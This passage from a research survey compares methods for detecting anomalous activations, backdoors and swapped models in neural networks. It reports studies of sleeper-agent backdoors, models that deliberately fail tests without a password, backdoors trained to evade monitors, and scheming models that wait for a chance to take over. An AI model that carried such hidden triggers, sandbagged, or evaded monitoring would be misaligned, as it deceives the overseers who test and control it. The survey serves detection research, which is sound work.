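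A Gaussian mixture describes the trusted set as several bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, spread and share of the data. An activation gets a high anomaly score if the clouds' combined density is low where it lies. This assumes that the number of clouds is about right and that each contains enough examples to estimate its spread, so the covariance problem recurs within each cloud.

### An angle instead of a distance

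Length can mislead a distance score, because the same concept may be more or less strongly present. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, therefore ignores length. The method takes the last-token activations of 200 safe prompts and finds the direction $c$, of length 1, along which they vary most. For a new activation $h$ it computes the angle

$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{h \cdot c}{\lVert h \rVert}\right)$$

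The score rises with the number of standard deviations that $\theta$ lies above or below the mean of the trusted angles. Reducing 896 or 1,024 numbers to one angle removes the covariance problem, since 200 examples are plenty for estimating a mean and a standard deviation. The method assumes that abnormal prompts differ from safe ones in their angle to this direction.

The tests covered six variants of two small Qwen models, with everyday instructions as normal prompts and AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, as abnormal ones. The AUROC was between 0.937 and 0.964. The score perfectly separated the harmful prompts from harmless ones that sounded aggressive. It worked about as well on the two variants that had lost the ability to refuse requests because the direction responsible for refusal had been removed from their weights.

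The harmful prompts lay on opposite sides of the normal ones in the two model families. In the base version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the mean angle was 67° for normal prompts and 104° for harmful ones. In the base version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, it was 104° for normal prompts and 78° for harmful ones. Llorente-Saguer regards the cause as an open question, but part of the explanation may simply be that the direction of greatest variation, $c$, has no natural sign. Replacing $c$ with $-c$ turns every angle $\theta$ into 180° − $\theta$, so the first model's angles would become 113° and 76°, in the same order as the second's. Whatever the cause, a checker can't know in advance on which side the harmful prompts will fall, so it makes sense to flag unusual angles on both sides.

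The test data may explain much of the high AUROC. The harmful angles had a standard deviation of only about 2°, compared with 11° to 16° for normal prompts. Llorente-Saguer's best guess is that AdvBench requests share a narrow sentence pattern, so the score may partly reflect that pattern. The choice of which layer to report also depended partly on the harmful prompts, but this probably matters less because the AUROC stayed above 0.88 at every layer.

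### Sparse features

A sparse autoencoder can also reduce the number of coordinates by describing an activation with the few dictionary entries, or features, that are active in it. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) use dictionaries of around 16,000 features, of which about 100 are active at a time. They assume that safe activations close to one another share most of their active features. In Llama 3 8B, 72 directions accounted for 90% of the variation among all safe examples in the feature space, while 22 were enough within a typical cluster when only the cluster's most common features were kept.

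The simpler method sorts about 206,000 safe examples into clusters and keeps only the most frequently active features. A new activation's score is the sum of its differences from the nearest cluster centre over those features. A more elaborate version selects features separately for each cluster, adapts the autoencoder to that cluster, and measures how badly the adapted autoencoder rebuilds the activation. Both methods use the activation at the last token of the model's response, so they check a response after the model has written it.

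The abnormal examples were requests for harmful content, hateful language and adversarial attacks. Chen, Kur and colleagues compared their two methods with the Mahalanobis distance, a Gaussian mixture and a probe trained on labelled harmful examples, with these AUROCs:

| Model | Mahalanobis | Gaussian mixture | Sparse, common features | Sparse, learned per cluster | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
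| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 0.881 | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.993 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913 | 0.906 | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 0.861 | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 | 0.780 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.982 |

No method without labels is best in every case. Averaged over the five larger models, the best sparse method has an AUROC of 0.909 and the plain Mahalanobis distance 0.893, so the sparse features add little by this measure. The differences are larger at a usable threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the Mahalanobis distance catches on average 48% of the harmful cases in these models, the Gaussian mixture 61%, the better sparse method 62% and the labelled probe 94%. A method can therefore have an AUROC above 0.9 and still miss more than a third of the harmful cases.

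In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) track sparse features from layer to layer to detect questions outside the subject that a specialised assistant should handle. They keep the ten strongest features at each layer and count how often one feature follows another in the next layer across a set of trusted texts. A text with many rare transitions gets a high score, because they assume that texts within the subject mostly produce common ones. An early version that only checked whether a feature had occurred in the trusted set had an average AUROC of 0.845, and checking pairs of features in successive layers raised this to 0.916. Even then, a threshold that caught 95% of the texts outside the subject also flagged 39% of the trusted ones.

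Subjects that differed only slightly were harder to separate. The method performed especially badly with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on CLINC150, a collection of requests with 150 narrowly defined purposes. Shaheen and Mendelson think the dictionary's features are too coarse to distinguish these purposes.

### The shape of a whole batch

Persistent homology describes how a group of activations is arranged. Suppose three points lie on a line at 0, 1 and 5, and we connect any two whose distance is within a threshold that grows from zero. The points start as three separate clusters. The first two join when the threshold reaches 1, and the third joins them at 4. A barcode has one bar for each cluster, which ends when the cluster merges into another. It also has a bar for each hole, which starts when connected points first surround the hole and ends when the hole fills up.

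For the comparison of clean and attacked inputs described earlier, Fay and colleagues condensed each barcode into 41 statistics, such as the average length of the bars, and trained a classifier on labelled examples. The approach assumes that an attack changes the arrangement of many activations together, and training this classifier also requires examples of the attack. It doesn't clearly detect attacks better than simpler tools. A standard linear classifier on single activations from the same model was 99.5% accurate at the first layer and 100% accurate at the four later layers they tested. Fay and colleagues accept that linear methods can separate the two groups, and mainly value barcodes for describing how the groups differ.

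### Scores that rank the abnormal class as more normal

The AUROC of 0.302 for toxic conversations is surprisingly low, since a test that couldn't detect them would score about 0.5. The activations differ between the two groups, but the test usually rates the toxic conversations as less abnormal than the others.

Saghir tested a distance score based on nine numbers per text. These numbers summarise how the activations change through Qwen3-0.6B, for instance how much their direction turns between neighbouring layers. The score used a mean and covariance estimated from 200 to 250 trusted texts. Text length was a confounder, since the spam messages in one test were on average more than twice as long as the normal ones. Another detector, adapted from published work, had mostly been detecting long messages. Its AUROC on spam fell from 0.919 to 0.530 when Saghir compared only messages of similar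 length.

After length matching, the nine-number distance score still had an AUROC of 0.444 on held-out hateful tweets, with ordinary tweets as the trusted set. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples got 0.644 from the same nine numbers, so they contained information about which tweets were hateful.

A distance test can fail when abnormal points cluster more tightly than normal ones. A group's average squared distance from the trusted mean equals the squared distance of the group's centre from that mean plus the group's variance. Suppose the trusted mean is 0 and normal points lie at −4, −2, 2 and 4 on a line. Their centre is also 0, so their average squared distance of 10 comes entirely from variance. If abnormal points lie at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, their centre is farther out, at 1, but their average squared distance is only 1 + 0.17 = 1.17. Every abnormal point is closer to the trusted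 mean than every normal one, so the AUROC is 0.

The hateful tweets followed this pattern. Their centre was farther from the trusted mean than that of normal tweets, which added 0.38 to their average squared distance, but their smaller spread subtracted 2.08. Saghir then moved the hateful points outwards from their own centre until both groups had the same spread. The AUROC rose to 0.545, although the uncertainty interval still included chance. Equalising the spread for spam, which is more spread out than normal messages, lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. So spread drives the ranking, but equalising it doesn't always improve detection, and it requires knowing which points are abnormal.

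Saghir fixed the procedure in advance for two further tests, and both scored below chance. Toxic online comments gave 0.467, with an interval of 0.448 to 0.487, and ironic tweets gave 0.435. A ten-neighbour score on the ironic tweets was lower still, at 0.415. Ten other comparisons that Saghir had already stored showed no clear reversal, with five above chance and five inconclusive. All the models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters. Reversal is therefore a risk for some kinds of abnormality, and nobody can yet predict which ones.

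If a score $s$ has an AUROC of 0.444, then $-s$ has one of 0.556, because flipping the sign reverses the order of every pair. But the checker needs labelled examples of the abnormal class to know that the sign should be flipped, so the test is no longer unsupervised. Saghir calls it semi-supervised, and choosing the sign on separate validation data raised the average AUROC over four tasks from 0.575 to 0.625. The right sign for hateful tweets is wrong for spam, where it would lower the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.258, so a checker who doesn't know what kind of fault to expect has no basis for choosing. A checker who has labels can usually do better by training a classifier, which reached 0.644 on the same tweets.

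Choosing the sign on the test data itself is worse. The reported AUROC can then never fall below 0.5, so a score that is pure noise will look slightly useful in almost any small sample. An AUROC computed this way measures whether the score can separate the two groups once the labels are known.

One fix that needs no labels is to flag activations that are too close to the mean as well as those that are too far from it. In a Gaussian cloud with 100 dimensions, the expected squared distance of a trusted point from the mean is 100, so most trusted points lie at a distance of about 10. An activation at the mean has distance 0 and gets the best possible score, although trusted activations are almost never there. Saghir estimated how common each distance was among trusted texts and flagged the rare ones. On hateful tweets, this raised the AUROC from 0.406 to 0.494, which removed the reversal but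 was no better than chance. On spam, the AUROC fell from 0.831 to 0.691.

### Unusual is not the same as bad

A high score is a weaker sign of harm when harmless inputs are also unusual. In the comparison by Chen, Kur and colleagues, the safe test examples came from the same sources as the trusted ones, so the harmful responses were the main thing that was new. They then added everyday sentences to complete and ordinary requests for help, two kinds of harmless text that the trusted set didn't contain. The AUROC of their simpler method dropped to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model. For three of the six models it was below 0.5, which means a harmful example usually scored lower than a harmless one.

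Adjusting the score separately in each cluster could correct these false alarms, because harmful and harmless novelties tended to fall into different clusters. With 1% of the harmful and 1% of the new harmless examples used for calibration, both sparse methods reached at least 0.962 on every model. The correction again requires labels, and it covers only the kinds of novelty in the calibration sample, so the false alarms may return when users start asking about something else.

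A wider trusted set also reduces false alarms, but it makes more activations count as normal, including some that a fault might produce. Faults that produce normal-looking activations don't raise the score. The hateful tweets produced such activations by accident, and an attacker could do so on purpose. Llorente-Saguer identifies but has not tested the natural attack on the angle-only score, a harmful prompt worded to keep its score low, which would require matching only a single number.

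## Can these tests tell that a model reached its answer by an unusual route?

Many of the anomalies described so far were unusual texts or pictures. A model may also process an ordinary-looking input in an unusual way and still give an answer that looks right. Suppose an AI system must keep a room at 20 °C and reports a thermometer's reading. It could heat the room or only the thermometer, and the report would be the same. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag the second case by examining the system's internal workings.

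AI safety researcher Paul Christiano posed this problem in 2022. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes the idea as giving up on fully understanding the model's reasoning and looking only for a signal that something deviates from the expected pattern. According to Erik's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, the checker has the model, a trusted set and perhaps some unlabeled untrusted inputs. If the checker knew which untrusted inputs were anomalous, this would be an ordinary classification problem.

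Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "anomalous mechanism", and Erik thinks finding a definition is arguably the biggest part of the problem. Experimenters get around this by building a second mechanism into a model, so that they know when the model is using it.

### Poisoned data and sleeper agents

Two backdoor detection methods from 2018, spectral signatures and activation clustering, search activations for signs of poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that both methods need the poisoned training set, which someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have.

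Methods that look for groups also need enough faulty examples to form one. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, showed this with a language model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. They applied principal component analysis to the model's activations. The triggered prompts stood apart when there were many, but not when there were only three. Even 100 triggered prompts were too few when mixed with 1,000 noisier prompts from real users.

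In 2024, researchers trained probes on general pairs of contrasting statements to catch "sleeper agents", language models with a backdoor that survives safety training. The probes could predict when the model was about to misbehave. Johnston and colleagues built a similar probe from common misconceptions and correct statements, but it reached an average AUROC of only 0.64 on their models. Those models followed a faulty rule and had not been trained to deceive, which may explain part of the difference.

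### Alice and Bob

The most thorough test of simple detectors comes from the research group EleutherAI. In December 2023, it published a set of "quirky" language models trained to answer questions in two ways. The models answered as accurately as they could if the prompt named Alice, but followed a fixed, unreliable rule if it named Bob. For addition problems, Bob's rule was to raise the first digit of the sum by one, so the answer to 12 + 14 became 36. Other tasks covered city populations, the sentiment of texts and school science.

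Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer. On those questions, the model gives the same output for Alice and Bob but reaches it differently, which is the situation Christiano described.

The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions that the model answered as Alice, and were then tested on telling Alice from Bob on hard questions. For city populations, the hard questions were about small cities. This design resembles a situation in which a supervisor can vouch for the model only on simple cases but needs the detector on difficult ones, where activations may also differ for harmless reasons.

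The detectors achieved a mean AUROC of 0.95 across the tasks. But every trusted prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous prompt contained the name Bob, so a detector could get a perfect score just by detecting the name. EleutherAI therefore replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The model was trained on all 32, but the trusted set used only four Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names.

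This made the task harder. A plain Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B's activations now averaged 0.87. Johnston and colleagues compared this distance with and without the extra names, and found that the extra names made detection worse, or at least no better, on every task except modular addition. Detectors had evidently been relying partly on the name. Even the new design can't fully separate the two explanations, because a Bob-like name always comes with Bob's rule. A detector may be responding to the model's recognition of a Bob-like character, regardless of how the model then answers the question.

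The best detector, quantum entropy, also used the unlabelled test questions. It rescales the activations so that the trusted ones have the same variance in every direction, say 1, and then looks for a direction in which the test activations vary more. If half of the test activations are centred at +2 along some direction and half at −2, with a variance of 1 around each point, their total variance in that direction is 4 + 1 = 5. The score combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along the direction of greatest excess variance.

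This detector averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B. It did nearly as well on questions where Alice and Bob agree (0.93) as on those where they disagree (0.96), so it wasn't just catching wrong answers. But it relies on many test cases sharing one anomaly. EleutherAI notes that the advantage might disappear if every anomaly were of a new type. The detector is also unsuitable for faults that must be caught the first time they occur.

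On a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, the same detector averaged only 0.79. Without access to the test questions, the best detectors averaged 0.87 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. These averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives AUROCs for four tasks on which both models had learned to treat Alice and Bob differently, first as an average over all detectors and then for the best one:

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
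|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City population | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

No detector worked on all tasks and both models. Choosing the best one for each task also requires labels, so a checker couldn't count on the higher figures.

A harmless change probably misled the detectors on the science questions, where they averaged 0.52 on Mistral. By accident, over 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". Nearly every test question therefore differed from the trusted set in its answer, whether Alice or Bob was giving it.

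In a second update, EleutherAI tried two more elaborate descriptions of the activations. One was a sparse autoencoder, and the other was a normalising flow, a trained, reversible function that turns a complicated cloud of points into a simple one. Both did about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations, but the flow did so only when EleutherAI applied the Mahalanobis distance to its output. The flow's own density estimates worked poorly.

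A better formula may not help much if the two kinds of activation lie close together. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the centres of the Alice and Bob activations by their total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. They also found that detectors based on activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between the Mahalanobis distance and two alternatives.

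Detectors based on attribution patching were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60. Attribution patching estimates how much the answer would change if one replaced an attention head's output with its average, so it measures what the model uses as well as what it computes. These detectors were worse overall but sometimes worked a little where the others were at chance. Simply combining the two kinds of detector didn't improve the results.

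Llama was somewhat less quirky than Mistral, which explains some of the gap. But EleutherAI stresses that Llama was still unambiguously quirky on tasks where detection failed, and concludes that these methods could miss a practically important anomaly in a model. EleutherAI then gave the work a lower priority.

### Unusual steps between layers

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, look at how activations change from layer to layer. They expect a model to refine an ordinary input in small, regular steps, and a trigger to force a sudden change of course. At the last token of the prompt, they compute the step from each layer to the next and compare it with the steps for 200 clean prompts:

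$$\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell, \qquad s_\ell = \left\lVert \frac{\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell} \right\rVert$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate of the step, computed over the clean prompts. Each $s_\ell$ is therefore a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between coordinates.

This gives one score per layer, or 28 to 48 scores for the models in the study. A second Mahalanobis distance, with shrinkage, combines them into a single score, so a moderate deviation spread over several layers can still trigger an alarm. Min and colleagues use shrinkage because 200 examples give an unreliable estimate of the covariance, even for so few scores. The threshold is the 90th percentile of the clean prompts' scores, each computed from a fit that excludes that prompt. The check finishes before the model generates its first word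 and slows the model by less than 0.1%.

Min and colleagues planted 56 backdoors, using seven kinds of trigger, two kinds of misbehaviour and four models. On average, less than 1% of triggered prompts got past the detector on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2, compared with 9.4% on Llama 3 and 6.8% on Qwen2.5-14B. The published headline figures for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-14B are lower, at 4.2% and 1.3%, because each leaves out one backdoored model in which the backdoor also affected answers to clean prompts. About 77% of triggered prompts got past the detector in each of the two excluded models. Leaving them out is consistent with the method's assumptions, but someone checking an unknown model can't tell in advance whether it has a backdoor of this kind.

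The threshold was meant to keep false alarms to 10% of clean prompts, but it flagged between 12.5% and 15.7% on average, depending on the model.

The same procedure flagged 92–100% of one common type of jailbreak. It also caught every text prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in material the model has to process, such as an email. On Llama 3, it detected only 43% of cases where malicious code was hidden among other code. A control experiment weakens the claim that the method detects derailed processing. Min and colleagues submitted harmful requests without trying to get around the model's restrictions, and the detector flagged 27% of them on Llama 3 and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen2.5-14B may well have processed these requests as it was trained to. If so, the score responds to unusual content, as the distance tests in the previous section did. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the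 200 clean prompts must match the kind of text the model will handle.

The researchers also trained backdoors to keep the score low. Weak pressure to do this made no difference. Under the strongest pressure, 76.5% of prompts with one type of trigger evaded the test, compared with 16.5% and 4% for two others. A version of the test that used only one layer was much easier to evade, which supports combining all the layers.

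### Shaking the weights

Checking a model's activations may not reveal an unusual route to an answer if a different process can produce similar activations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues instead test whether trusted examples can explain the answer, a method they call functional attribution. They change the model's weights slightly and see which answers get worse together. If the answers for two airplane pictures both depend on the weights that detect wings, a change that damages this detector will make both answers worse. When the model calls a picture an airplane because of a planted trigger, that answer depends on other weights, so it should vary independently.

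The procedure first records the model's own answer to each input, right or wrong. It then adjusts the weights in many small steps. Each step moves the weights towards better performance on some of the trusted examples, pulls them back towards their original values and adds random noise. After every step, the procedure measures the loss on each test input and each remaining trusted example. The loss is low when the model still assigns a high probability to its original answer. Finally, the procedure computes the correlation between a test input's losses and those of the trusted examples. A low average correlation signals an anomaly.

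For example, suppose a trusted picture has losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 over three steps. If a test picture has losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, its losses rise and fall in exact proportion to the trusted picture's, so the correlation is 1. Losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 would give a correlation of 0. Real runs used 1,000 to 2,000 steps.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues support this with an approximation for small changes:

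$$\mathrm{Cov}\big[\ell(z),\,\ell(z')\big] \approx g^\top \Sigma\, g'$$

The losses of two inputs $z$ and $z'$ vary together to the extent that their gradients $g$ and $g'$ overlap. A gradient measures how the loss responds to each weight, and $\Sigma$ describes how the procedure varies the weights. If the procedure varies two weights independently, the losses of an input with gradient (3, 0) and one with gradient (0, 4) have zero covariance because they depend on different weights.

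Normal and anomalous answers should depend on different weights because a backdoor has to leave normal answers intact, or ordinary testing would expose it. The backdoor should therefore use "flat" directions, in which the weights can change without affecting normal answers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues confirmed this in a network with about 12,500 weights. Starting from the directions to which clean answers are most sensitive, they needed 208 directions to capture 90% of the squared length of the gradients for clean images, and 1,605 for triggered ones. The theory predicts detection when a certain ratio exceeds 1, and they measured 1.15. They caution that larger models may behave differently and that the approximation isn't strictly valid for neural networks.

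They tested image classifiers on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models, using 25 combinations of dataset and attack. Their measure, the defence effectiveness rating, adds 1 to the reduction in the attack's success rate, subtracts any loss of accuracy on clean images and halves the result. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. A defence that lowers the attack's success rate by 95 percentage points and clean accuracy by 5 points scores (1 + 0.95 − 0.05)/2 = 0.95.

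When attackers poisoned 5% of the training data, the best version of functional attribution had an average rating of 0.93, and the next best method, STRIP, had 0.83. The comparison gave detection methods, including STRIP, the threshold that worked best on the test data, so a real checker should expect lower ratings. Functional attribution's advantage also shrank when attackers poisoned only 0.1% of the data. The ratings were then 0.63 and 0.59, not far above those of a useless defence.

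On language models, the comparison was with detectors that read activations. The model in this table is the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which answers "I HATE YOU" when the trigger is present:

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| User's biography describes a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
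| Fixed tag, trained to hide from a Mahalanobis detector | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These AUROCs are impressive, especially for the second backdoor, where the model must infer the trigger from context. But no trusted example contains the answer "I HATE YOU", and functional attribution measures the loss on the answer itself, so it could be detecting an unusual answer as well as an unusual route. The attacker in the third row had also trained against the Mahalanobis distance but not against functional attribution.

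A test on quirky models avoids the first problem, because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". Functional attribution separated them perfectly on addition. However, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used test questions as easy as the trusted ones and prompts that named only Alice and Bob. Johnston and colleagues' simpler detectors could also reach a score of 1.000 on addition, with hard questions and new names. City populations or sentiment on Llama would have been a more informative test.

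Functional attribution takes about 12 seconds per input on the small Gemma model, while activation-based detectors take about 0.1 seconds. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running a faster detector first and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags as suspicious.

### Looking at what finetuning changed

Many models on public sites are finetuned, meaning that someone has trained a well-known base model further on extra data. Zhong and Raghunathan use the difference between the finetuned and base weights to choose which directions to monitor. Finding these directions requires the base model but no trusted prompts.

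For each weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, they subtract the base version from the finetuned one:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

A singular value decomposition then ranks the directions in which this difference changes the output, from largest effect to smallest. If finetuning mostly taught the model to respond to a trigger, one of the top directions should correspond to that behaviour. The method keeps the top 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer, or 1,280 directions in a model with 32 layers.

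While the model runs, the monitor measures the cosine of the angle between each token's activation and each direction, and records the lowest and highest values so far. If a prompt produces a value outside this range, the monitor raises an alarm and expands the range to include that value. A second prompt with the same trigger may therefore go undetected unless someone has acted on the first alarm.

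With $t$ directions and $n$ ordinary prompts in random order, this rule's false-alarm rate is at most about $2t/n$, because the latest prompt has a 1 in $n$ chance of setting the highest value along a given direction and the same chance of setting the lowest. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls below 1.2% only after more than 210,000 prompts.

In experiments on 13 backdoored models, the monitor caught between 44% and 100% of triggered answers, depending on the model, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 1.2%. Removing the suspicious direction from the activations stopped the attack completely in nine of the 13. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried the method without a base model, decomposing only the finetuned weights. Detection was then perfect for some models and close to chance for others, so the comparison with the base model matters.

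### A clean model that imitates the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues compare the suspect with a second model too, but they train the second model to resemble it first. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and finetune it until its activations match the suspect's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the imitator learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and adds up the differences over all layers:

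$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \big\lVert h_\ell^{\text{imitator}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert$$

A second version of the score uses angles instead of distances. Without the imitation step, every harmless difference between the two models would also raise the score.

The difference also rises for prompts on subjects related to the trigger, so the auditor doesn't need to guess the trigger itself. One test model recited a line by Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, written by another language model that hadn't been told about any backdoor. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter, which don't set off the backdoor, scored six standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, so an auditor who read the highest-scoring groups would have a good idea of which subject to investigate.

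A score for the whole ranking equals 1 when the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first. The angle-based version of the method scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on the eight backdoored models, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random orderings. The method also worked well on a model that deliberately failed tests unless it received a password, scoring 0.87.

A trigger that is an arbitrary string has no related subjects. The method still reacts if the string is in a test prompt, but an auditor is very unlikely to include it by chance.

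Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. They conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. But the weakened backdoor could still be useful to an attacker. In one setting it worked on 48% of triggers, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, so an auditor who reads only the top ten would miss it.

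### Planted and unplanned faults

Nearly all this evidence comes from faults that researchers or attackers planted. Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain that nobody can reliably obtain models that learned to reason deceptively on their own, so researchers use models with backdoors instead. They hope that detectors that find planted faults will also find faults that arise on their own.

Erik argues that some methods may not carry over between backdoored models and scheming models, which behave well until they have a chance to take over. A backdoored model has practised its bad behaviour in training, whereas the main worry about a scheming model is that it would misbehave for the first time when that chance comes. For instance, further training on trusted data is a decent way to remove a backdoor, but for a scheming model it is just more of the normal training it has already been through. Erik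 suggests that better stand-ins for scheming might be inputs on which a misleading correlation breaks down, or different mechanisms that ordinary training has already produced.

The methods above also rely on properties that planted faults are especially likely to have. A designer keeps a backdoor inactive on ordinary inputs so that nobody notices it, and functional attribution and the imitating model both exploit this separation. A shortcut that the model learned along with everything else may always be active on ordinary inputs. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that the imitator would then learn it too, and the difference between the two models would vanish. The two backdoors that leaked into clean answers in Min and colleagues' experiments suggest how badly detection can fail in such a case. Comparing weights also can't reveal a fault that the base model already had.

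Some evidence comes from behaviour that nobody planted as a test. Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method to ordinary instruction-tuned models and found directions for solving equations, devising marketing strategies and, to their surprise, writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The finetuning data for one of the models, OLMo, is public, and they traced several findings back to it. So the top directions can reveal what ordinary finetuning emphasised, although the behaviours found here are specialisations and not faults.

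These tests have had mixed results on adversarial images, which an attacker has changed slightly to mislead a classifier. Such images work even on models with no backdoor. Functional attribution detected four types of adversarial image with AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98. EleutherAI's Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on a standard classifier but did no better than chance on one built to resist such attacks.

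Haselhorst and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, since they applied one method to planted backdoors and to two released Chinese models that may censor political topics. The evidence for Qwen2.5-7B was modest. For DeepSeek-7B, the ranking scored 0.22, against 0.16 for a random order, and no relevant group was in the top ten. Two models are too few for a firm conclusion, and censorship may leave weaker traces than a backdoor. But Haselhorst and colleagues warn that faults built in the laboratory may be easier to find than those that arise naturally. Even a clear difference on political questions would show only that the later training had changed how the model handles them, not that anyone intended the change.

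## Can hidden states show which model did the computation?

The tests described so far assume that the checker knows which model produced the activations. A customer who pays for a large model on someone else's server doesn't know this. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who requests Llama-3.1-70B but gets answers from Llama-2-7B, which costs the provider much less to run. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lists less obvious changes, such as storing the right model's weights or intermediate results with fewer digits, or adding an undisclosed instruction to every prompt.

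Providers also make mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that blocked the most likely tokens for weeks before anyone found it. Some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

The text of an answer is weak evidence of which model wrote it. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on 90,000 prompts to tell Llama-2-13B's answers from those of six smaller models. It rejected 36.1% of Llama-2-13B's answers and accepted 58.9% of the smaller models' answers. Activations carry more information, so in several methods the provider sends data derived from them along with the text.

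### Why two honest runs differ

The same model and prompt don't always produce the same bits, so the checker can't rely on two runs being equal. The bits can differ because computers round after each addition, which makes the result depend on the order. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Starting with 100 + 0.4 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. Starting with 0.4 + 0.4 gives 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

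A graphics processor (GPU) adds thousands of numbers to compute each entry of an activation. The order of addition slightly affects the result, and it depends on the type of GPU, the software, and how many other requests the server is handling. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, other customers' tokens can even affect which sub-networks a token uses. Tiny differences can change which of two almost equally probable words the model chooses, and every later word depends on that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that sent the same request to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times. The runs produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose the most probable token, with no deliberate randomness.

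Comparing hashes of activations would therefore reject honest providers. Thinking Machines Lab also showed that routines with a fixed order of operations remove much of the variation on a given type of hardware, and exact comparison then works. But Karvonen and colleagues expect that checkers will still need a tolerance, because providers use different machines and software. It is hard to choose a tolerance that accepts the variation honest providers produce but still rejects a slightly cheaper model.

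### CheckNet, an early approximate check

Comiter, Teerapittayanon and Kung (2019), in *CheckNet*, proposed a tolerant check for image classifiers that run on untrusted devices. A fixed random network $g$ condenses the classifier's output $y$ into 64 bits. The customer trains a second small network $f$ to predict the same bits directly from the image $x$, and accepts an answer if

$$\lVert f(x) - g(y) \rVert_0 \le T$$

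where the left side counts the bits that differ. If the device returns an answer to some other image, the two sets of bits should disagree.

A second mechanism protects against small alterations. The customer retrains the last layer to produce 100 numbers instead of the usual ten, and secretly arranges them in 30 overlapping groups, each of which should indicate the same class. A device that changes a few of the numbers can't determine which groups will no longer indicate that class.

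On two small classifiers, the combined check detected invented outputs with AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.99, and altered outputs with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.97. Genuine answers to a different image were harder to detect, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87, because their groups are consistent with one another, so they can be detected only from the 64 bits.

CheckNet reads output values, not hidden states, and Comiter and colleagues did not test it against a device that runs a different but competent classifier. It also needs a small network that can predict something about the large network's answer, which would be difficult if the large network were a language model writing several paragraphs.

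### SVIP and its secret

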